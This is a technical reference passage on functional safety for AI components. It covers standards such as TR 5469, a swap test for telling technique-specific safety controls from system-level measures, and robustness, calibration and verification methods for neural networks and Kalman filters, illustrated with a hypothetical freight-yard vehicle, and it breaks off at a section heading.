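# Safety controls for particular AI techniques and safety measures for whole systems

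## Techniques, systems and two kinds of safety control

An AI technique is a method by which a program turns inputs into outputs, such as a neural network, a statistical estimator or a set of hand-written rules. Engineers assemble machines and services from several such programs, and each technique can fail in its own ways. A neural network, whose behaviour depends on numerical weights adjusted to fit training examples, can give a confident wrong answer to an input unlike those examples. A Bayesian estimator, which computes probabilities from an explicit model of the world, can report near certainty because the model is wrong. Engineers respond to such failures by building controls into the technique itself, such as special training for a neural network, or by arranging the rest of the machine so that a wrong output does no harm, for example by adding a separate sensor that can apply the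 brakes.

Even before software existed, engineers designed machines around parts that might fail. The vocabulary for this practice comes from functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with devices that must work correctly to keep people safe.

### Harm, hazard, risk and safety functions

The field's basic standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It covers safety systems that use electrical, electronic or programmable parts, and committees for individual industries, such as railways, derive their own standards from it. The IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reproduced the definitions from IEC 61508 in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is the Indian edition of that report and has the same text.

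In these definitions, harm covers injury to people and damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a "potential source of harm", and a hazardous event is one that may result in harm. The textbook chapter *Safety* gives the example of a delivery robot that goes too fast on a pavement while failing to recognise pedestrians. The robot is in a hazardous condition, but no harm occurs if nobody is in its way. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable".

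Under that last definition, somebody has to decide what is tolerable. The criterion is the current state of the art in TR 5469, and "the current values of society" in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, objected that an earlier version of the definition did not specify who accepts the risk. More than 5,000 people a year were dying on German roads at the time, and Germans kept driving, so German roads were safe by that definition. The objection is a fair reading of the wording, but some threshold is unavoidable because every product carries some risk. ISO and IEC warn in their guide that "safe" does not mean protected from all hazards.

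Another of Ladkin's complaints no longer applies. Under the older wording, damage to property counted as harm only if it led to people being hurt. So when an Airbus A340 overran the runway at Quito in 2007 and was written off with nobody injured, the accident did not count as a hazardous event. Under the wording in TR 5469, the damage to the aircraft is itself harm.

A safety function is meant to bring equipment into a safe state, or keep it there, when one specific hazardous event threatens. For example, brakes that stop a vehicle short of a pedestrian perform a safety function against collision but not against a battery fire. TR 5469 does not define "safe state". A glossary from the equipment maker Schneider Electric gives the definition in IEC 61511-1, the related standard for process plants, as "state of the process when safety is achieved", which depends on how safety is defined. A more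 workable reading is a condition that the system can enter and in which the hazard no longer threatens harm. For most ground vehicles that means standing still, but an aircraft in flight has no equally simple safe state.

IEC 61508 ranks the means of reducing risk in three steps:

1. inherently safe design
2. guards and protective devices
3. information for end users

ISO/IEC put safe design first because it removes a hazard or reduces the risk by changing the product or the way it operates, and such a change is likely to stay effective. In Ladkin's example, a car's wheels might work loose, and limiting its speed prevents the forces that would loosen the wheel fastenings. Guards come second because experience shows that even good ones can fail or people can get round them. Information comes last because users may not follow it, and it should not replace a guard that the designer could have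 fitted.

Functional safety belongs to the second step, and TR 5469 covers only that step. It contains no method for using AI in safe design or in information for users. Safe design can reduce risk without a safety function. For example, halving the top speed of a driverless vehicle reduces the risk, whatever technique is used for steering.

### Techniques and artefacts

None of these definitions refers to how a component computes its output. Connecting them with AI requires separating what a component does from how it does it. *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2020) makes this distinction between "techniques", the methods and algorithms used to build a system, and "artefacts", kinds of system described by what they do.

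They list fourteen categories of technique, among them neural networks, probabilistic and Bayesian approaches, planning, and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). They took these from two earlier studies of keywords in the AI literature, partly in order to count which techniques safety papers discuss. For the artefacts, a group of researchers each proposed a list and then revised the lists together until they agreed, on the rule that no artefact's definition may depend on how the thing achieves its function. Ten artefacts came out. Three of them matter most here:

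- An estimator takes an input and returns an estimated output, as a face recognition system or a medical diagnostic model does. (The paper calls this mapping "injective", which cannot be meant in the mathematical sense, since a classifier gives many different images the same label.)
- An agent perceives its surroundings and acts in them. Examples are a self-driving car and a robotic cleaner.
- An optimiser looks for the best combination of elements under given constraints, as in train scheduling.

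The relation between the two lists is many-to-many. An estimator can use a neural network, a Bayesian model or a decision tree. A neural network can be part of an estimator if it recognises faces, or part of what the paper calls a creator if it generates them.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give the example of a classifier, a kind of estimator that sorts inputs into classes. Suppose a safety engineer wants to know why a classifier called an object a pallet. A simple decision tree is a branching series of questions about the original measurements, such as whether the object is taller than a metre or whether it is moving, so the engineer can explain the result by reading off the branch that the object followed. A deep neural network produces its answer through many layers of arithmetic on learned weights, and no single step corresponds to a reason that a person would give. Both are the same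 kind of artefact and do the same job, but interpretability is a serious safety problem for the network and a much smaller one for the tree.

The word "simple" matters in that example because TR 5469 cautions that decision trees in real applications quickly become too complex for anyone to follow. Whether people can follow a model therefore depends on its size as well as the technique.

In the scheme of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, techniques underlie the artefact, and the actual hazards occur in the artefact. A decision tree running on a laptop, for example, does not physically injure anyone. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, an earlier paper by most of the same researchers, lists safety-relevant traits, several of which apply whatever the technique: whether the system can physically affect the world, whether it runs for long periods without a reset, and whether an operator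 can step in and halt it.

### The swap test

Safety controls, like safety problems, may or may not depend on the AI technique. To tell which controls do, we can imagine replacing the AI component with one that does the same job, with the same inputs and outputs, but uses a different technique. If the control still works with no changes, even to its settings, it is a system-level measure. If it has to be redesigned, it is a technique-specific control.

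The test was devised for this reference. ISO and IEC draw a similar distinction in TR 5469, between the architecture around an AI component and methods that make the component itself more reliable, but it doesn't match this one exactly, as one of the cases below shows. The test also doesn't measure how good a control is, so a badly placed stop button still passes.

An emergency stop is the easy case. Somebody presses a button, a circuit cuts the drive power, and the brakes close. The circuit works the same way whether a neural network or a set of rules is steering. This is true only if the stop bypasses the AI component. In some designs, the component has to process the stop message and act on it, so its inner workings matter. For this reason, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues ask whether a system's goals support an operator's intervention, or at least do not conflict with it.

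Adversarial training falls at the other end. It is a way of training a neural network to withstand small, deliberately chosen disturbances of its input. In ordinary training, the procedure adjusts the network's weights θ to make the average error on the training examples small. In adversarial training it first looks for the worst disturbance δ of each example, up to some size ε, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the disturbed example:

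minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an input, y its correct label, f_θ the network, and L a measure of error. Adversarial training is technique-specific because it usually finds both δ and the new weights by following gradients, that is, by calculating which small change raises or lowers the error fastest. Hand-written rules have no weights to adjust. A decision tree changes its answer in jumps, so it has no useful gradient to follow, and an engineer who wanted the same protection for a tree would have to devise another procedure.

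A monitor that reads neuron activations is harder to classify. Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes on the way to its output. The monitor compares them with the network's patterns from familiar data and raises an alarm when they look abnormal. The system then switches to a backup, which may be a plain controller or simply power-off. ISO and IEC put such monitors under architecture, alongside backup functions and output limits. The detector is technique-specific by the swap test, because a rule set has no activations to read and even a second neural network would need a new record of what is normal. The switch and the backup pass the test because they need an alarm but do not depend on how it arose.

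A vote among three networks is a different kind of mixed case. The voter compares three outputs and passes on the majority's. It would do the same for three decision trees, so the mechanism isn't specific to neural networks. But how much the vote helps depends on whether the networks make the same errors. Suppose that each network wrongly reports "no person" in a fraction p of the cases where somebody is there. If the three err independently, the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.01 this is about 0.0003, roughly one-thirtieth of the error rate of a single network. If all three err on the same images, the majority is wrong with probability 0.01, and the vote doesn't help. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several parts fail at once.

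How close the voting components come to being independent depends largely on how their makers built them. TR 5469 lists ways to make them differ, such as using separate development teams, different training data, different rules for labelling that data, and different sensors. Only some of these methods carry over to other techniques. For example, three copies of one rule set will always agree when given the same input, and retraining on other data cannot help because they were never trained. When one technique replaces another, designers can keep the voter, but they have to argue afresh that the vote reduces risk.

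Similarly, the rule "slow down when confidence falls below 0.9" depends partly on the technique. Any component that reports a confidence can feed it, but 0.9 may mean that one component is right nine times in ten and another only six times in ten. Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right, varies with the technique and the training. An engineer who swaps the component but keeps the threshold can therefore change how the control behaves. For mixed controls like these, it is more useful to ask which part would still work after a swap than to force the whole control into one class.

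### An example: the yard vehicle

A hypothetical unmanned vehicle moves trailers between the gate and the loading docks of a freight yard where people also walk. Four parts of the vehicle affect their safety.

A neural network finds people in the images from the vehicle's cameras. For each image, it returns a box around each thing it classifies as a person, with a confidence between 0 and 1. It processes each image without any memory of earlier ones.

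A Kalman filter, which is a Bayesian estimator, turns these detections into tracks. For each person, it keeps an estimate of position and velocity and the uncertainty of that estimate. Between images, it predicts where the person will be next. When a new detection arrives, it moves the prediction towards the measured position, and it moves it further the more precise the measurement is assumed to be in the filter's settings. The difference between the measurement and the prediction is called the innovation.

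The planner is a set of rules written by engineers. It uses the tracks and a map of the yard to choose a path and a speed. One rule might reduce speed near any tracked person, and another might hold the vehicle at a crossing until the crossing is clear.

The laser scanner at the front of the vehicle measures the distance to whatever is ahead and triggers the brakes when anything enters a set zone. It does not distinguish people from pallets. It shares no sensor or software with the other three parts, and its brake signal does not pass through the planner.

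In the terms of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, the network and the filter are both estimators, made with different techniques, and the vehicle as a whole is an agent. In functional safety terms, the hazardous event is the vehicle striking a person, the safe state is standing still, and the scanner and brakes together perform the safety function. This control passes the swap test, since an engineer could replace the neural network with any other means of finding people without changing the scanner. The network is not part of the safety function but still affects it, because the scanner has to act each time the network misses a person and the planner drives towards them. TR 5469 has a separate usage level for AI with this kind of indirect influence, and its example is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system.

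## Neural networks: how they fail and the controls made for them

The neural network is the only one of the yard vehicle's four parts that got its behaviour from examples. Engineers wrote the planner's rules and chose the Kalman filter's model of motion and the scanner's stopping zone. For the network, they chose a structure and a set of labelled images, and a training procedure computed the weights.

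A network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights W, adds a constant to each result, and usually replaces negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU:

h = ReLU(Wx + b)

The last layer of a classifier produces one score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the largest of them is the network's confidence:

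p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

This arithmetic is ordinary software, and engineers can check it with the usual methods. The difficulty is in the weights, according to ISO and IEC in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469. An assessor can review parameters that engineers set by hand, because they reflect what the engineers know, but the learned weights of a large network are too complex to review. The training data takes the place of a written specification, so a tester checking how the detector treats a person half hidden behind a pallet has no requirement to test against, only whatever images of that kind the training set contains. Repairs are also hard to isolate, because retraining can change all the weights. If engineers add images of crouching people to fix one weakness, the detector may get worse at something else.

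Adversarial examples are inputs deliberately altered to change a network's output. The alterations can be tiny because many small effects add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, where each number is a brightness from 0 to 1 and every weight has size 0.01. Changing each number by 1/255, one brightness step in an ordinary digital image, always in the direction that raises the score, increases the score by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.015. A deep ReLU network also behaves like a weighted sum within small regions of its input space.

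Confidence can be high on unfamiliar input because softmax only compares the classes the network was trained on with one another. Suppose a classifier is trained to recognize pallets, people and trailers, and an image of a forklift mast produces the logits 8, 2 and 1. Its confidence in "pallet" is then 99.7%, although the mast is none of the three.

Engineers also cannot identify which weight in a neural network meets a given requirement, whereas an auditor can trace a planner's rule about crossings back to the hazard that prompted it. VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, has 138 million weights, and ISO and IEC warn in TR 5469 that people cannot trace each parameter to a requirement even in networks that have been deliberately simplified.

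Clause 10.3 of TR 5469 lists ways to make such a component more reliable, including robust learning, compression, attention maps, and protection of data and parameters. Robust learning includes adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal guarantees. The list omits detecting unfamiliar input and using several networks together because TR 5469 classifies them as architecture.

### Adversarial training

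Adversarial training, as described above, fits the weights to the worst disturbance δ of each training example within a limit ε. For images, ε is commonly the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. The standard way to search for the worst δ is projected gradient descent. The procedure starts from a random δ within the limit, calculates how the error L would respond to a change in each pixel value, moves each value a small step α in the direction that raises the error, and cuts back any change larger than ε:

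δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇_δ L), −ε, ε)

After perhaps ten such steps, the method updates the weights on the altered image. Each update therefore needs ten extra passes through the network, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual. The method needs gradients with respect to both the input and the weights, but it adds no computation at run time.

The result isn't guaranteed, because the search may miss the worst δ and a better attack may find it later. It also doesn't cover anything outside the ε limit, such as fog, dusk and unfamiliar objects. ISO/IEC TR 5469 mentions another example, stickers. Researchers have fooled networks by putting them on real objects, which changes a few pixels by a lot instead of all pixels by a little.

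Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on ordinary images. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 versions of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their training. The version with the original training classified 76.19% of test images correctly, and most of the versions that scored lower were adversarially trained. If a yard operator expects no attackers, adversarial training may therefore make the yard less safe overall, because the system could miss more people. ISO and IEC accept that protection against attack can conflict with functional safety, and that leaving out this protection is sometimes appropriate when the only possible attackers are also the only possible victims.

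### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that adversarial training lacks, by changing how the classifier is used. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent class. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability of the most frequent class under this noise and p_B that of the runner-up. No change to the input with a Euclidean length below the certified radius

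R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can alter the returned class. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If all we know about the runner-up is that p_B is at most 1 − p_A, the radius becomes σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof considers the worst case among all classifiers that return "person" on a share p_A of the noisy copies. For a shift in a given direction, the classifier whose share falls the most has a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction. A shift of length r lowers its share from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Every other classifier with the same p_A keeps at least as large a share, so the proof doesn't require knowing the network's weights.

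Suppose σ is 0.25 and the network labels 90% of the noisy copies "person". Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, the certified radius is 0.32. An attacker could change one pixel value by 0.32, or about 82 of its 255 steps, without changing the answer. But if the attacker spreads the change evenly over all 150,528 values, the guarantee covers a change of only about 0.0008 per value, or a fifth of a step.

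In practice, engineers have to estimate p_A by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all agree, we can be 99.9% sure that p_A is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 0.62, the most that this sample size can certify. Certifying every image from a camera that takes ten a second would then require 10,000 runs of the network every second. A larger σ allows a larger radius but hides more detail, so engineers normally train the network on noisy images as well.

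The guarantee also covers only whether the answer stays the same, so a smoothed classifier can misclassify a crouching person as a pallet and still have a large certified radius around that input.

### Detection of unfamiliar input

Because softmax confidence can be high on a forklift mast, researchers have devised other scores for how unusual an input is, with an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Many use the activations φ(x) in the layer just before the logits. One family stores the average activations μ_c of each class c in the training data, and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how activations vary together. For a new input it computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class and takes the smallest:

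d_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

If even the smallest distance is large, the activations do not resemble those of any known class. Such a detector needs access to the activations and the training data, but the network does not have to be retrained.

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a more abnormal score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) includes tests of networks trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and then given photographs from two similar collections. Plain softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 80.27%, and a Mahalanobis detector reached 58.69%. With a threshold that got 95% of one group right, softmax confidence got 54.80% of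 the other group wrong. On the yard vehicle, such a detector would either stop the vehicle for a large share of familiar images or miss a large share of unfamiliar ones. These test cases are hard because the unfamiliar photographs look much like the familiar ones, but a yard also has many hard cases.

Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 detectors on their 56 networks with eight collections of unfamiliar images, and no detector was best in every case. On average, detection improved with a network's accuracy, as many researchers had assumed, but only up to the accuracy of the original training recipe. Beyond that, detection declined slightly. Some newer recipes blend training images together, which raises accuracy but compresses the activations, so that familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more.

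Published scores can also be too high, as *Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) showed. Some detectors learn from examples of unfamiliar images, and researchers normally test them on other images from the same collection. Lee and Kang instead tested them on a collection that the detectors had not learned from. For a simple linear detector, the average AUROC fell from 98.91% to 91.65% on 11 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and from 94.51% to 74.70% on six CIFAR-100 architectures. The detector had largely learned to recognise the collection. On CIFAR-100 it did worse than a score that needs no fitting, which reached 80.84%. Tuning one constant on a separate validation collection did not cause a similar drop. The yard vehicle will meet objects that are not from any collection, so the lower figures are the ones to use.

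Detection also depends on what the strange object looks like. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), the test images showed pills and metal nuts with coloured marks, some similar in colour to the region the network relied on and some different. For the nuts, one detector had an AUROC of 78.79% on the similar marks and 42.33% on the different ones, worse than guessing. Four other activation-based detectors showed the same pattern to varying degrees. A network trained to ignore everything except the relevant region may retain little information about a strange object elsewhere for a detector to use.

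No detector of this kind helps with mistakes on familiar input, such as an ordinary person in ordinary light whom the network simply misses.

### Calibration

A rule that slows the vehicle when confidence falls below 0.9 relies on good calibration, which researchers measure with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin b, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions n_b in the bin out of N in total:

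ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The simplest remedy is temperature scaling. After training, engineers divide all logits by one constant T, which they choose to make the correct labels as probable as possible on held-out labelled data. If there are two classes and their logits differ by 4, the confidence is 98%. Setting T = 2 reduces the difference to 2 and the confidence to 88%. The method needs only the network's logits, but it doesn't change their order, so it can't correct wrong answers.

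Temperature scaling works well on familiar data but can worsen calibration on corrupted data. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six ImageNet networks. On familiar images, scaling reduced the calibration error of one of them, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016. They also tested the networks on 95 artificially corrupted versions of the test images, in five degrees of severity. At the worst severity, the calibration error of another network, EVA, was 0.034 higher with scaling than without it. The likely reason is that the newer networks in the study were underconfident on familiar images. Corruption lowers accuracy faster than confidence, so without scaling it at first brings the two closer together. Scaling removes the underconfidence beforehand, so corruption makes the networks overconfident.

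*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives a starker example from satellite images. Under heavy cloud, one network's calibration error was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it, so stated confidence and actual accuracy still differed by about 40 percentage points. The researchers had fitted T on clear images only, which gave no information about how far to lower the confidence under cloud.

Adding images unrelated to the task to the calibration data can help a network stay calibrated when its inputs change. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 networks on eight tasks with real changes between training and use, such as a new hospital scanner or a different region. For single networks, adding photographs of textures gave the best calibration under these changes. About one texture for every ten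 ordinary images worked well. But on several tasks the textures made calibration on familiar data worse, so engineers have to decide whether familiar or changed conditions matter more.

Calibration error is an average, so it can be low even when a network's confidence is badly wrong in some conditions. Suppose that predictions with 90% confidence are right 97.5% of the time by day and 60% at dusk, and that four in five of them are made by day. They are right 90% of the time overall, so the calibration error for that bin is zero. Calibration also can't help when a person detector misses somebody completely, because it returns no box and therefore no low confidence value that could trigger the vehicle to slow down.

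### Ensembles and Bayesian neural networks

One set of weights gives one opinion, but many other sets would fit the training images about as well. A Bayesian neural network uses this fact. It starts from a prior distribution over the weights θ, updates it with the training data D, and averages the predictions over the resulting distribution:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ ≈ (1/K) Σ_k p(y | x, θ_k)

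Nobody can compute this integral exactly for millions of weights, so practical methods draw K sets of weights from an approximate distribution. An ensemble is a cruder way to get a similar average. Engineers train K networks from different random starting points and average their outputs. If three networks estimate the probability of a person at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10, the average is 0.65. Engineers can also treat the disagreement as a warning, which they could not get from a single network.

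Both methods need several sets of weights and usually several runs for every input. Ensembles have the better record. Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles of three networks were better calibrated than single networks on both familiar and changed data. Applying ordinary temperature scaling to each network before averaging worked best on changed data. The texture photographs that had helped single networks often made ensembles worse. Roschewitz and colleagues also cite a 2023 comparison by Seligmann and colleagues, in which ensembles performed better on changed data than any single Bayesian method.

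The satellite results in *Beyond Accuracy* are less favourable to ensembles, which reduced the error under heavy cloud but left much of it. A Gaussian-process output stage, a Bayesian method applied only to the last part of the network, did better, roughly halving the overconfidence at similar accuracy. The two studies used different tasks and kinds of change, so they do not show which method a yard vehicle should have.

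Common-cause failure limits an ensemble just as it limits a vote. If no training image shows a person carrying a ladder, every member may miss such a person with equal confidence. Averaging over weights cannot supply information missing from the data. Ensembles also do not reliably stop attacks, because adversarial examples made for one network often work on others, as ISO and IEC point out in TR 5469.

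### Formal verification

All the evidence described so far comes from samples of inputs. Formal verification is an attempt to prove that the output f(x) lies in a set Y for every input x in a set X. X might be all images within ε of a given photograph, and Y all outputs in which "person" has the highest score.

Most leading tools pass bounds through the network layer by layer. For example, a tiny network might have one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and output y = h₁ + h₂. To prove that y never exceeds 1.5, a tool first bounds each neuron between 0 and 1. This shows only that y is at most 2, so the proof fails. The bounds are loose because they don't account for h₁ and h₂ never both being positive. The tool therefore splits the problem into two cases. When x is between 0 and 1, h₂ is zero and y is at most 1. When x is between −1 and 0, h₁ is zero and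 y is again at most 1, which completes the proof. In a real network, a tool may have to split on thousands of neurons, and each split can double the number of cases. The tool also needs the network's complete structure and all its weights.

Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and 11 in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). In the 2026 round, the organisers ran every tool on hardware of equal cost with a time limit for each problem. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found an input that violates it in the other 1,182.

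| Networks | Weights | Property | Proved | Refuted | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, turn advice for aircraft | 13,000 | ten rules linking aircraft positions to advice | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | same class after changes to one or more pixels | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | not stated here | at least one box still finds the object | 66 | 0 | 72 |
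| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | same class after small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | same class after changes of 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Traffic sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | same class after pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 45 |

Whether a proof is feasible depends on more than the network's size. The winner solved every VGG16 problem but left 77 unsolved on transformers with about 1/2,000 as many weights. Some VGG16 problems allow changes to only one pixel, while the transformer set excludes problems that a simple method could prove. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU.

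Training can make a network's robustness easier to prove, but it can also make the network less accurate. One set of problems in the competition came from six networks trained for provable robustness. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, one of these networks classified 83.54% of the test images correctly, and for 66.04% its answer was both correct and provably stable against changes of 2/255. For a network of the same design trained for changes of 8/255, the corresponding figures were 57.19% and 35.49%. The competition used 60 of the harder problems from this set, and the winner solved 38.

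For the yard vehicle, the main limit is what engineers can state as a property. Nobody can write "every image that contains a person" as a set of limits on pixel values. One group of problems deals with camera movement, which is closer to what engineers care about. The winner solved 99 of 100, but the movements are about a hundredth of a millimetre. Other problems join the network to a second one that generates images, for example of a vehicle at a given distance, so that X can be a range of distances. The proof then covers the images that the generator can produce, which may differ from what a camera would record. Even for ACAS Xu, whose properties have a plain meaning, proving a property of each piece of advice is not enough to prove one about the aircraft's path.

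Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so only once. Another tool reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but that set contains hardly any false properties that could have exposed an error. The same tool had ten incorrect results on other problems. Vibecheck, which came second, had no incorrect results, although its developers had an AI coding agent write it in two months. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that others can check, which would reduce the need to trust the tool.

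### The rest of the clause 10.3 list

Several simpler methods of robust learning are in routine use. Regularisation penalises large weights, and dropout switches off random parts of the network during training so that it cannot depend on any one of them. Both reduce overfitting, in which a network fits accidental details of its training images. Data augmentation adds altered copies of images, such as rotated ones, and fault-aware training simulates hardware errors. These last two methods cover only the alterations and errors that developers anticipated.

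Compression makes a network smaller by storing weights with fewer digits, removing unimportant weights, or training a simpler network to imitate the original. The smaller network is easier to verify, but it is a different network, so engineers have to repeat the tests and proofs done on the original. ISO and IEC say imitation gives some protection against attack, because it can smooth the gradients that attackers follow. This protection looks weak, since an attacker can craft a deceptive input on another network and use it on this one.

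Attention maps highlight the parts of an image that most affected an output. They might show a developer that a system meant to detect people is responding to high-visibility vests instead. Each map only partly explains a single prediction, so a set of reassuring maps is weak evidence of how the system will handle other images.

Protecting data and parameters helps guard against tampering before the network is in use. Someone who can alter the training data may plant a weakness that normal tests never trigger. TR 5469 covers recording where data came from, controlling access, removing neurons that stay inactive on clean data, and briefly retraining the network on data the developer has kept secure. None of these measures corrects an unintentional gap in the data.

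### What a change of technique would undo

If engineers replaced the yard vehicle's network with another technique, such as a decision tree or hand-written rules, they would have to rebuild most of these controls, though rarely from scratch.

| Control | What they would have to rebuild | What they could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | the attack and the training procedure | the size of change to withstand |
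| Randomised smoothing | training on noise, the choice of σ | the vote and the radius formula |
| Activation-based detection | the score and its threshold | the test images |
| Temperature scaling | the constant T, or the whole method if there are no logits | the labelled data and the error measure |
| Ensembles | the members and the case that they differ | the averaging |
| Bayesian neural networks | the distribution over weights | the principle of averaging over models |
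| Formal verification | the method of proof | the written property |

Randomised smoothing comes closest to passing the swap test, because its proof holds for any classifier. But a set of rules that fails on noisy images would get small certified radii or none, so the guarantee would be true but no longer useful. In formal verification, the property is the part that can be reused, because an engineer who has managed to state what the component must do can test or prove that any successor does it.

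These controls can stop working after a change in training recipe as well as after a change of technique. Krumpl and colleagues tested 56 networks with the same architecture and training images, and found that a detector that worked well after one training recipe could do badly after another. The yard vehicle's engineers would therefore have to recheck the detector's alarm and the calibration after every retraining, even if the network's accuracy had improved.

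## Bayesian estimators: how they fail and the controls made for them

Unlike the network's learned weights, the assumptions behind the yard vehicle's Kalman filter are few and explicit. They describe how people move and how much the detections scatter, and engineers can check each one separately. But the filter also calculates its uncertainty from these assumptions, so errors in them make the stated uncertainty unreliable too.

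### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A Bayesian estimator starts from a prior p(x), a probability distribution over an unknown quantity x before the latest measurement. The likelihood p(z | x) describes the sensor: it gives the probability of each measurement z for each possible value of x. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution of x after the measurement:

p(x | z) = p(z | x) p(x) / p(z)

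Suppose the prior puts a person about 10 m along a lane with a variance of 4 m², and the detector then measures 12 m with a variance of 1 m². If both distributions are Gaussian, the posterior mean is the average of the two values, weighted by the inverse of their variances. This gives a mean of 11.6 m, with a variance of 0.8 m². If the detector had measured 30 m, the posterior mean would be 26 m, but the variance would still be 0.8 m². The stated uncertainty would not reflect the clear contradiction between the prior and the measurement.

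More data does not correct a misspecified model, meaning one whose assumptions are wrong. Suppose the camera mount has slipped, so that every measured position is 2 m too far away, and engineers average 100 measurements of a person standing still. If each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 1 m, the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1 m but is centered 2 m from the true position, an error of 20 standard deviations. As data accumulate, the posterior of a misspecified model usually narrows around the value that makes the model's predictions fit the data best, which may not be the true value. Bayesian neural networks have the same weakness.

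One remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, so that each measurement counts for less. For Gaussian noise this is the same as dividing the measurement's variance by η. With η = 0.1, the posterior standard deviation in the camera example rises from 0.1 m to 0.32 m. This makes the estimator less overconfident, but the estimate is still 2 m off.

### The Kalman filter

A Kalman filter applies Bayes' rule over and over to a quantity that changes. The simplest version tracks one number, such as a person's position along a lane, and stores an estimate x̂ and its variance P. At each step it first predicts. If the model is that people stay roughly where they are, the prediction is

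x̂⁻ = x̂  and  P⁻ = P + q

where the process variance q allows for the person wandering between measurements. Then the filter updates the prediction with a measurement z, whose noise has variance r:

K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + r)

x̂ = x̂⁻ + K(z − x̂⁻)

P = (1 − K) P⁻

The gain K, between 0 and 1, is the share of the innovation z − x̂⁻ that goes into the new estimate. The yard vehicle's filter has the same structure, but it also estimates velocity and uses matrices instead of single numbers. The measurement z appears only in the equation for x̂. The gain and the reported variance depend only on the engineers' settings and the number of steps, so they would be the same even if every measurement were wrong.

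If the model is right, no other estimator has a smaller average squared error. Real motion and real sensors rarely fit these linear equations exactly, so navigation systems normally use the extended Kalman filter, which replaces curved relationships with straight lines near the current estimate. In *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, a NASA handbook revised in 2025, Carpenter and D'Souza (2018) call this method ad hoc, but report that NASA used it on well over a hundred Space Shuttle missions, and many others, without anyone attributing a failure to it. The teams who achieved that record simulated their filters at length. A foreword to the revised edition warns that many engineers who use Kalman filters today do not fully understand the assumptions, and that the analysis tools of the Apollo and Shuttle years seem to have been lost.

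Engineers can check these assumptions by estimating r from recorded detections of a post at a known position, and by comparing the motion model with recordings of people walking. The arithmetic also needs checking. As Cantone and Chirkis (2019) explain in *Safety Considerations With Kalman Filters*, a guide for US Navy safety engineers, rounding errors can gradually produce negative variances, which are invalid and may crash the program. A common fix is to restore the symmetry of the variance matrix after every prediction.

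### A filter with the wrong model of motion

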